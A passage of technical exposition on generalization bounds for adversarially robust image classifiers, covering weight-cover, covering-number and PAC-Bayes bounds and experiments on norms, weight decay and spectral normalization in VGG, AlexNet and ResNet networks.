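The weight cover gives the same expression without √(ln n), which is about 3.3 for 50,000 examples. Since hd is the number of weights in the first layer, both bounds depend on the number of parameters. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri also have a bound that does not depend on the width, but it requires further assumptions about the weights.

### Is the bound comparable to ordinary ones?

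Xiao and colleagues describe their bound as comparable to ordinary Rademacher bounds. They compare its factor h√(L ln L) with the second factor of the covering complexity R, which lies between L^(3/2) and L^(3/2) × h, but leave out the norms that multiply these factors. The covering bound contains the product P of the spectral norms, whereas the adversarial bound contains the product M of the Frobenius norms. The second factor of R reaches L^(3/2) × h only when every layer is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, and M is then h^(L/2) times P. For ten layers of width 1,000, M is then 10^15 times P.

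The peeling bound of Golowich and colleagues is the most direct comparison, because it assumes limits on the same Frobenius norms. For ten layers of width 1,000, the adversarial bound is about 30,000 times larger even when ε = 0, so the increase comes from the proof rather than the attack.

Much of the excess is easy to remove by replacing M with P throughout. This works because the argument that replaces one layer at a time holds equally well with spectral norms, and the count of matrices in the list holds for a ball in any norm. *Bridging the Gap* quotes the 2022 version of the bound in this form, with operator norms.

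The remaining norms can go inside the logarithm if the loss lies between 0 and 1. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to every network in the finite list, and use the fact that every other network is within t of a member of the list on all inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust generalization gap is then at most

2t + √( (Lh² ln(6L(B + ε)P/(γt)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The norms no longer multiply the number of weights. Long and Sedghi used this kind of argument for ordinary bounds on convolutional networks, and the intermediate adversarial example extends it to the worst-case loss. Xiao and colleagues do not take this step, because they integrate up to the largest output that the norms allow. *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) also covers the space of parameters, for networks whose layers imitate the steps of an iterative algorithm.

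The table shows the effect on a network with ten layers, each of width 1,000 and stable rank 4. It uses 50,000 training examples, γ = B and t = 0.01, and ignores the small difference between B and B + ε.

| Version of the weight-cover bound | Spectral norm 1 in each layer | Spectral norm 1.5 in each layer |
|---|---|---|
| Product of Frobenius norms in front, as published in 2026 | 2.6 million | 150 million |
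| Product of spectral norms in front | 2,500 | 140,000 |
| Product of spectral norms inside the logarithm | 30 | 36 |

The last version is by far the smallest, but it is still vacuous. The network has 10 million weights, and the bound drops below 1 only with more than 40 million training images. An attack with ε equal to a tenth of B raises the bound by only about half a percent, so the attack can affect it noticeably only through the training error, which counts every example whose worst-case margin is below γ.

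The version with the logarithm also shows why a finite γ is useful in this setting. Attias and colleagues' bound on the robust gap uses the VC dimension and, according to Xiao and colleagues, grows with the number of perturbations the adversary can choose from, which is infinite for an ordinary attack. The weight cover works even with infinitely many perturbations because a small change in the weights changes every margin only slightly.

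### Covering the attack instead of the weights

Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022) apply the ordinary covering argument to an enlarged dataset. As Xiao and colleagues describe it in *Bridging the Gap*, the method uses a finite grid of perturbations, fine enough that moving from any allowed perturbation to the nearest grid point hardly changes the loss. It adds each grid perturbation to each training example. The ordinary argument applies because the enlarged dataset is fixed.

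The number of points in the enlarged dataset is exponential in d, because a grid in d dimensions has exponentially many points. The cover depends only on the logarithm of this number, which is proportional to d, and the capacity term contains the square root of that logarithm. This gives the ordinary covering bound, with the spectral norms in the product and the (2,1) norms in the sum, multiplied by a factor that Xiao and colleagues estimate as at least of order √(Ld). The depth L enters because the grid has to be finer when the network magnifies changes more, and the logarithm of a product of L norms grows with L. If the norms are close to 1, the dependence on L in this factor largely disappears.

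For CIFAR-10 and ten layers, √(Ld) is about 175, a large factor for an attack that increases an image's norm by at most 6%. However, it replaces the explicit factor h in the weight cover, and the resulting bound is tighter when the (2,1) norms are small.

### A cover that works for every input

In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao and colleagues aim to remove both extra factors. For layers with spectral norms ‖W_i‖, let A_i be the sum of the absolute entries of W_i. They state a robust generalization bound of order

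B̃ × P × ( (A_1/‖W_1‖)^(2/3) + … + (A_L/‖W_L‖)^(2/3) )^(3/2) / (γ√n),

up to logarithms, where B̃ is the greatest length of an attacked input. This is B + ε for a Euclidean attack and at most B + ε√d for an ℓ∞ attack. Apart from B̃, it has the form of the first version of the covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues.

The proof reuses the sparse approximation from the ordinary covering argument, which replaces W with an average of k matrices that each have one nonzero entry. When the norm is the sum of absolute entries, the list of possible averages does not depend on the inputs. Xiao and colleagues call this list a uniform cover because, for every set of inputs Z and every W, it contains a W′ for which W′Z is close to WZ.

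However, the proof has a gap at this point. The definition lets W′ depend on Z, but in the argument for the whole network, Z comes from the intermediate adversarial examples, which depend on the approximating network and so on W′. This makes the choice of W′ circular. The printed proof treats the approximation as valid for all pairs of networks at once, which the definition does not guarantee.

A stronger approximation closes the gap at the cost of a logarithmic factor. Choose the k single-weight matrices at random, as before, and compare their average W′ with W directly. The matrix Bernstein inequality, a standard result about sums of random matrices, gives an average with

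‖W − W′‖ ≤ about A√(2 ln(2h)/k),

where A is the sum of the absolute entries of W, provided that k is not too small. This W′ depends only on W. It changes the output for any inputs Z by at most ‖W − W′‖ × ‖Z‖_F, so the dependence of the adversarial examples on W′ no longer matters. The number of terms k has to be larger by a factor of about 2 ln(2h) than for fixed inputs, and the errors then pass through the later layers as in the ordinary covering proof. At width 1,000, this raises the bound by a factor of about 4.

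Even with the gap closed, the adversarial bound does not match the best ordinary one. It uses the sum of absolute entries, while the revised covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues uses the (2,1) norm, which can be smaller by a factor of √h. For a matrix of width 1,000 with entries of equal size, that factor is about 32, though Xiao and colleagues call the difference minor. The approximation behind the (2,1) norm depends on the inputs, so it does not carry over directly to the adversarial case.

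The sum of absolute entries can also make the bound worse than the weight cover. In the ten-layer example with stable rank 4, a matrix with entries of equal size has A_i = 2,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms of the width and the sample size, the 2024 bound is better than the weight cover with spectral norms in front only if A_i is below about 180. It therefore helps only for networks in which a small fraction of the weights makes up most of the sum. The 2026 paper by Xiao and colleagues does not cite the 2024 result and presents only the weight cover.

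## PAC-Bayes bounds under attack and the norms of adversarially trained networks

The worst input depends on the weights, and this also obstructs the PAC-Bayes proof, which compares a network with noisy copies of itself. Each copy has its own worst input, which may be far from the trained network's.

A small network shows how much the scores can then differ. Its input x is a single number, and its two scores are 5φ(x) and 6φ(x) + φ(−x). The first class is correct, and the adversary may move the input from 0 by up to 1. The margin is −|x|, so the inputs 1 and −1 are equally bad. If noise raises the weight 6 to 6.01, the worst input is 1, where the scores are 5 and 6.01. If noise lowers it to 5.99, the worst input is −1, where the scores are 0 and 1. This difference of 0.02 in one weight changes the first score at the worst input by 5, but the worst-case margin only moves from −1.01 to −1.

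### Assuming a steep loss

Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, proved bounds for specific attacks instead of the worst case. The simplest of these attacks is the fast gradient method, which perturbs the input by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, rescaled to length ε.

Rescaling is harmless when the gradient is long. When it is short, a tiny change in the weights can reverse the attack. The gradients (0.001, 0) and (−0.001, 0) differ by only 0.002, but the resulting attacks differ by 2ε. Farnia and colleagues therefore assume that the gradient has length at least κ for every label and at every input within ε of the possible data. Two gradients z_1 and z_2 then produce attacks that differ by at most

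(2ε/κ) × ‖z_1 − z_2‖.

The proof next limits how much the noise in the weights changes the gradient. This step needs an activation with a smooth slope, such as tanh or the ELU (a smoothed relative of the ReLU), and it excludes the ReLU itself. The network then magnifies the shift in the attack by up to P, the product of the spectral norms. The resulting bound on the error under this attack is the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound with B + ε in place of B, P(1 + C) in place of P, and a slightly larger term for an unlucky sample. Here

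C = (ε/κ) × P × (‖W_1‖ + ‖W_1‖‖W_2‖ + … + ‖W_1‖‖W_2‖…‖W_L‖).

As κ approaches 0, C and the bound both grow without limit. Even for a fixed κ, C depends heavily on the spectral norms. In a ten-layer network, C is 10ε/κ if every layer has spectral norm 1 and about 9,800ε/κ if every layer has spectral norm 1.5.

Training to a low loss also forces κ to be small. If the network assigns an example a cross-entropy loss of 0.01, the gradient with respect to the scores has length at most 0.014, so the gradient with respect to the input has length at most 0.014P. For ten layers of spectral norm 1 and the radius of 2.44 that Farnia and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, C is then at least 1,700. They found well-spread gradient lengths in networks trained with limited spectral norms, but only measured them at the training images. The assumption must hold at every input within ε of the data.

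They also analyse the projected gradient method, which takes many small steps of size α. Each step starts from a point that the noise has already shifted, so the errors accumulate in a geometric series with ratio (2α/κ) × Λ, where Λ = P × (the sum in C) limits how fast the gradient can change. Farnia and colleagues used 15 steps of size 0.325 on CIFAR-10. With those steps, ten layers of spectral norm 1 and κ = 1 (its largest possible value here), the ratio is 6.5 and the series adds up to about 3 × 10^11.

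A third attack replaces the fixed radius with a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance. If λ exceeds Λ, there is exactly one worst input and it changes smoothly with the weights, so 1/(λ − Λ) replaces ε/κ and the proof needs no lower limit on the gradient. But Λ is 10 for ten layers of spectral norm 1, so such a network would not meet this condition at the λ of about 0.1 used in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

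Each of these theorems concerns a single attack, so none of them bounds the error under a stronger one.

### Following the worst-case margin instead of the scores

The assumption about κ is unnecessary. In *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023) prove a bound for the true worst case without it. Their proof tracks changes in the margin, which barely moved in the example above, instead of changes in the scores. The worst-case pairwise margin for two classes i and j is the smallest value of f_i(x′) − f_j(x′) over all allowed inputs x′. An example's worst-case margin is the smallest of its worst-case pairwise margins between the correct class y and each wrong class.

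The inequality for comparing worst cases, which also underlies the weight cover, applies directly to these margins. It shows that the pairwise worst cases of the trained and the noisy network differ by at most the difference between their pairwise margins at one allowed input. That input has length at most B + ε. The ordinary perturbation lemma limits how far the scores move there, and a difference of two scores moves at most twice as far. Noise U_i in the layers therefore changes every worst-case pairwise margin by at most

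2e × (B + ε) × P × (‖U_1‖/‖W_1‖ + … + ‖U_L‖/‖W_L‖).

This argument needs no formula for the attack, no lower limit on the gradient and no smooth activation.

The step from the noisy network back to the trained one must also use pairwise margins. It is enough that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes every pairwise margin by less than γ/2. The two inequalities from the non-adversarial proof then hold with worst-case losses in place of ordinary ones.

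The rest of the proof does not change, and even the constant 42 in the noise scale stays the same. With probability at least 1 − δ, every ReLU network satisfies

robust test error ≤ robust training margin loss at γ + O( √( ((B + ε)²L²h ln(Lh) Φ + ln(Ln/δ)) / (γ²n) ) ),

where the robust training margin loss is the fraction of training examples whose worst-case margin is at most γ. The PAC-Bayes complexity Φ is the same as without an attack, and setting ε = 0 gives back the ordinary theorem. In the example with ten layers of width 1,000 and stable rank 4, an attack with ε = B/10 raises the capacity term from about 3,500 to 3,850.

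The bound of Xiao and colleagues does not contain the factor 1 + C that appears in the bound of Farnia and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues understate the improvement because they restate the earlier bound for ReLU networks, which it does not cover, and omit the square on 1 + C.

They also describe their bound as tighter than the robust bounds from covering numbers, but whether it is depends on the network. Ignoring constants, it is smaller than the weight-cover bound with spectral norms in front only if L² × r × ln(Lh) is below h × ln(3L), where r is the average stable rank. With L = 10 layers of width h = 1,000, r must be below about 3.7. For this network, the weight-cover bound with the norms inside the logarithm is far smaller than both.

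### Where the dimension enters

The factor B + ε may seem to conflict with the lower bound of Yin and colleagues, which contains ε√d. The two results concern different attacks, however. The theorem above limits the Euclidean distance, whereas the lower bound is for ℓ∞ attacks. For an attack limited in the ℓp norm, Xiao and colleagues measure B and ε in that norm and replace B + ε with

max(1, d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × (B + ε).

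The first factor is 1 for p up to 2 and √d for p = ∞. Changing all d pixels by ε moves an image a Euclidean distance of ε√d, so the upper and lower bounds depend on the attack in the same way. They still differ by the same factors of depth, width and stable rank as the upper and lower bounds without an attack.

The theorem also extends to attacks that are not defined by a norm, such as rotating an image or changing its colours. In that case B + ε is replaced by D, the greatest length of any input the adversary can produce. CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1 have length at most about 55, so if a typical image has length 28, an adversary who could replace it with any other image would only double the capacity term. The robust training loss, however, would be at least 90%, because the network could resist this attack on only one of the ten equally common classes, by giving every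 image that label. As with the weight cover, the attack affects the bound almost entirely through the training loss.

### Residual and tensor networks

For residual networks, Xiao and colleagues use ‖W_i‖ + 1 instead of ‖W_i‖ in the perturbation lemma, as in the ordinary setting, and obtain the same robust bound with Φ replaced by

(‖W_1‖ + 1)² × … × (‖W_L‖ + 1)² × ( ‖W_1‖_F²/(‖W_1‖ + 1)² + … + ‖W_L‖_F²/(‖W_L‖ + 1)² ).

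For ten layers with spectral norm 1 and stable rank 4, this is about 10 million, compared with 40 for a plain network. If the layers make only small corrections, with spectral norm 0.1, it falls to about 2.2.

The published proof leaves out one step. The usual argument first rescales the layers so that they have equal spectral norms, but rescaling a residual layer changes the function, because the added input does not scale with it. Giving each layer its own noise scale should repair the proof, though it adds a small extra term. Farnia and colleagues use this method for activations that also do not allow rescaling.

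Low rank can also reduce the capacity term under attack. *Transformed Low-Rank Parameterization Can Help Robust Generalization for Tensor Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies networks whose inputs have several channels, such as the colours of an image. With a single channel, its robust bound is the weight cover with a product of Frobenius norms and the square root of the number of weights. Limiting each h × h matrix to rank r replaces h² in the count with 2hr. For width 1,000 and rank 4, this reduces the count from a million to 8,000 and divides the capacity term by about 11. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, adversarial training with infinitely small steps pushes very large networks of this kind towards low rank. However, low rank does not imply small norms, and in the measurements, adversarial training makes the norms larger.

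### The bounds for trained networks

Xiao and colleagues trained VGG-19 networks on three datasets, with and without adversarial attacks, and evaluated the PAC-Bayes bounds. The gaps are in percentage points. The bounds limit an error rate, which cannot exceed 1.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gap, ordinary training | 1.13 | 9.21 | 23.61 |
| Ordinary bound | 1.33 × 10^4 | 1.34 × 10^9 | 3.41 × 10^11 |
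| Robust gap, adversarial training | 9.67 | 51.41 | 78.82 |
| Robust bound | 3.23 × 10^4 | 5.97 × 10^10 | 1.66 × 10^13 |

Every bound is vacuous by at least four orders of magnitude. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this as their main limitation and note that it affects ordinary norm bounds just as much. They cite Mustafa and colleagues' non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound for networks under attack, but it applies to networks with random weights. The table's robust bounds are also not strict guarantees, because attack algorithms give only a lower bound on the robust training loss.

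The bounds do better at ranking networks. The six entries form 15 pairs, and the bound orders 13 of them the same way as the gap does, for a Kendall correlation of 0.73. Much of this agreement comes from the difficulty of the datasets, as in the AlexNet experiments of Bartlett and colleagues.

The size of the bound is a worse guide to the gap than its ranking. Moving from ordinary to adversarial training multiplies the bound by 2.4 on MNIST, 45 on CIFAR-10 and 49 on CIFAR-100, and the gap by 8.6, 5.6 and 3.3. MNIST therefore has the smallest relative increase in the bound but the largest in the gap.

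The attack radius accounts for very little of the factor of 45 on CIFAR-10, because an ℓ∞ attack of the usual size increases the norm of an image by only about 6%. Nearly all of that factor must come from larger weights or smaller margins, which raise √Φ/γ. If the margin and the stable ranks stayed the same, raising the spectral norm of each of the 19 layers by only 22% would be enough.

### Norms and margins in 88 networks

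In the 2026 paper that introduced the weight cover, Xiao and colleagues ran a larger experiment. They trained 88 VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, varying the size of the training set. Adversarial training used 20 small steps to find a harmful change of up to 8/255 per pixel, and the test used 40. They measured the product M of the layers' Frobenius norms divided by the margin γ, so the experiment tests the Frobenius bound rather than Φ. For γ they used the fifth percentile of the training margins, measured on attacked images for the adversarially trained networks.

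M/γ was consistently larger after adversarial training. Limiting the largest sum of absolute weights into any unit, instead of the Frobenius norm, gave the same pattern with even larger products. The margins were only modestly smaller after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the plotted fifth-percentile margins all lie between about 4 and 9, so most of the increase in M/γ comes from the weights.

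For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the errors in percent were:

| Training | Test condition | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean images | 0 | 10.45 | 10.45 |
| Ordinary | Attacked images | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Adversarial | Clean images | 0 | 26.34 | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | Attacked images | 0.02 | 58.92 | 58.90 |

The robust gap of 0 after ordinary training is not a success, because the network misclassifies every attacked image in both sets.

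Xiao and colleagues explain the other three gaps by splitting each bound into the factor M/γ, which depends on training, and a constant factor, which contains the depth, the width, the input length, the attack radius and the number of examples. The rise in the clean gap from 10.45 to 26.34 points comes with a larger M/γ, and they attribute it to the weights. The further rise to 58.90 points happens within a single network, and they attribute it to the larger constant in the adversarial bound.

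The explanation for the rise within one network is weak. Most of the increase in the constant comes from the weight-cover proof and remains when ε = 0. The 2023 paper, which shares three authors with the 2026 paper, had already concluded that such mismatches between ordinary and robust bounds were "solely due to mathematical issues". In the PAC-Bayes bounds, the constants differ only because the robust bound replaces B with B + ε, an increase of about 6% here, while the gap more than doubles.

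The norms cannot explain this rise either. The network has the same weights on clean and attacked images, so Φ and M are also the same. Of the quantities in the bounds, only the margins, which are smaller on attacked images, could explain the rise, but the reported measurements do not compare one network's margins on clean and attacked images.

### Do larger norms cause the robust gap?

Xiao and colleagues argue in both papers that larger norms probably contribute to the robust gap. In the 2026 paper they suggest that networks with small norms may be unable to fit the attacked training images, so training has to find weights with large norms, which generalize badly.

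Part of this mechanism follows from the definition of a margin. Take two training images with different labels, a Euclidean distance s apart, and suppose an adversary may move each by up to ε. To keep a worst-case margin of γ on both, the difference between the two scores has to change by 2γ over a distance of only s − 2ε. This requires

P ≥ √2 × γ / (s − 2ε).

If s = 4, the required P doubles when ε goes from 0 to 1. Robust fitting can therefore raise the minimum norm for a given margin. The inequality does not explain why the measured norms are so far above this minimum, or show whether they harm generalization.

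The comparison between ordinary and adversarial training cannot settle the second point, because adversarial training changes much more than the norms. It makes the training problem harder, and harder problems produce larger norms and larger gaps even without an attack, as CIFAR-10 with random labels shows. Zhang and Louis argue that a measure should stay the same under changes to a network that don't affect its behaviour, because otherwise it is hard to tell whether the measure reflects a causal relationship. Products of norms do not meet this condition. The 88 networks also cover a narrower range of settings than the 2,187 in the study by Jiang and colleagues, where the spectral measures correlated negatively with the gap for every setting.

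Weight decay is a more direct test because it acts on the norms. Xiao and colleagues compared adversarial training with and without it for VGG-16 and VGG-19, and found that weight decay reduced both the robust gap and M, but M by far more. The robust gaps all lie between about 58 and 70 percentage points, while M ranges over roughly three orders of magnitude for VGG-16 and five for VGG-19. Although these ranges include different training set sizes, they show that very large changes in M accompany small changes in the gap.

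When Xiao and colleagues raised the weight-decay coefficient for VGG-16 from 0.001 to 0.009, the Frobenius norms fell steadily but the training error rose. The robust gap was smallest for coefficients between about 0.003 and 0.007. From 0.006 upwards, the fifth-percentile margin was negative, so the network misclassified more than 5% of the attacked training images and M/γ was no longer meaningful. At 0.009, training and test error were both 90%, chance level for ten classes.

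Some of the reduction in the gap therefore comes from fitting the training data less well. The robust test error improves only if the training error rises by less than the gap falls. The norm measure was lowest at a coefficient of 0.004, but its value there, 6.0 × 10^12, was still about three times the 1.9 × 10^12 of ordinary training. Xiao and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between training accuracy and generalization.

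The CIFAR-100 results add little to this question. With all 50,000 training images, adversarially trained VGG-16 and VGG-19 networks classified only 19% and 21% of attacked test images correctly, and Xiao and colleagues consider the dataset too small to study how the norms behave. The gap between robust training and test accuracy also depends on the training method. They note that newer methods have reduced it to about 20 points on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy of about 80% in training and 60% in testing.

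### Limiting the spectral norms during training

If large spectral norms harm robust generalization, limiting them should help. Farnia and colleagues tested this with spectral normalization, which divides each matrix W by max(1, ‖W‖/β) during training so that no spectral norm exceeds β. They chose β from four to six candidate values using a validation set of 500 images.

An earlier method by Miyato and colleagues limited the spectral norm of a convolutional layer's small filter, but the norm of the whole layer can be larger because the filter can magnify the same pixel several times as it slides over the image. With the limit set to β = 1.6, the two convolutional layers of an AlexNet had true spectral norms of 7.72 and 7.45, so their product was about 22 times larger than intended. Farnia and colleagues instead estimate the norm of the whole convolution by repeatedly applying the layer and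 its transpose to a test vector. One repetition per training step is enough because the weights change slowly.

They tested 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method. Test accuracy rose in 31 and stayed the same, to the nearest percentage point, in the other 11. The options for β included no limit, so the procedure could fall back on training without normalization when normalization did not help. The table shows some of the results in percent, measured under the attack used in training.

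| Dataset and network | Attack in training | Train / test without normalization | Train / test with normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | None | 100 / 79 | 100 / 79 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Fast gradient | 98 / 54 | 93 / 63 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Projected gradient | 99 / 50 | 92 / 62 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | None | 100 / 80 | 100 / 83 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Projected gradient | 99 / 49 | 100 / 55 |
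| SVHN, AlexNet | Projected gradient | 100 / 78 | 85 / 81 |
| MNIST, ELU network | Projected gradient | 99 / 97 | 100 / 97 |

The ResNet result is the most informative because robust test accuracy rose by 6 points while the network still fitted all the attacked training images. The improvement therefore did not come from fitting the training data less closely. On SVHN, however, the gap shrank from 22 points to 4 mainly because training accuracy fell by 15 points.

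The improvement does not show that the bounds describe the mechanism behind it. Spectral normalization tightened the ordinary bound for AlexNet by a factor of about 100, but test accuracy without attacks stayed at 79%. It tightened the bounds for the gradient attacks by a factor of about 10^5, and test accuracy under those attacks rose by 9 to 12 points. Since P and the margin scale together, the bound improves only if training with limited spectral norms finds weights with larger margins relative to P.

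A smaller Lipschitz constant can also improve robustness without any change in capacity, because it limits how much any attack can lower a margin, on training and test images alike. Farnia and colleagues found that spectral normalization made AlexNet more robust to all three attacks even without adversarial training, which suggests that this direct effect accounts for some of the gain. Combining spectral normalization with adversarial training worked better than either alone.

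They also compared several forms of regularization for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 under the projected gradient method. Accuracies are in percent.

| Regularization | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 48 | 52 |
| Spectral normalization | 92 | 60 | 32 |
| Weight decay | 84 | 55 | 29 |
| Batch normalization | 100 | 54 | 46 |
| Dropout | 99 | 52 | 47 |

Weight decay left the smallest generalization gap, but spectral normalization gave the best validation accuracy. The comparison is biased toward spectral normalization, because Farnia and colleagues tuned its β but tried only one strength each for weight decay and dropout. Batch normalization raised validation accuracy by 6 points without limiting the norms or lowering training accuracy, so controlling the norms is not the only way to improve robust generalization.
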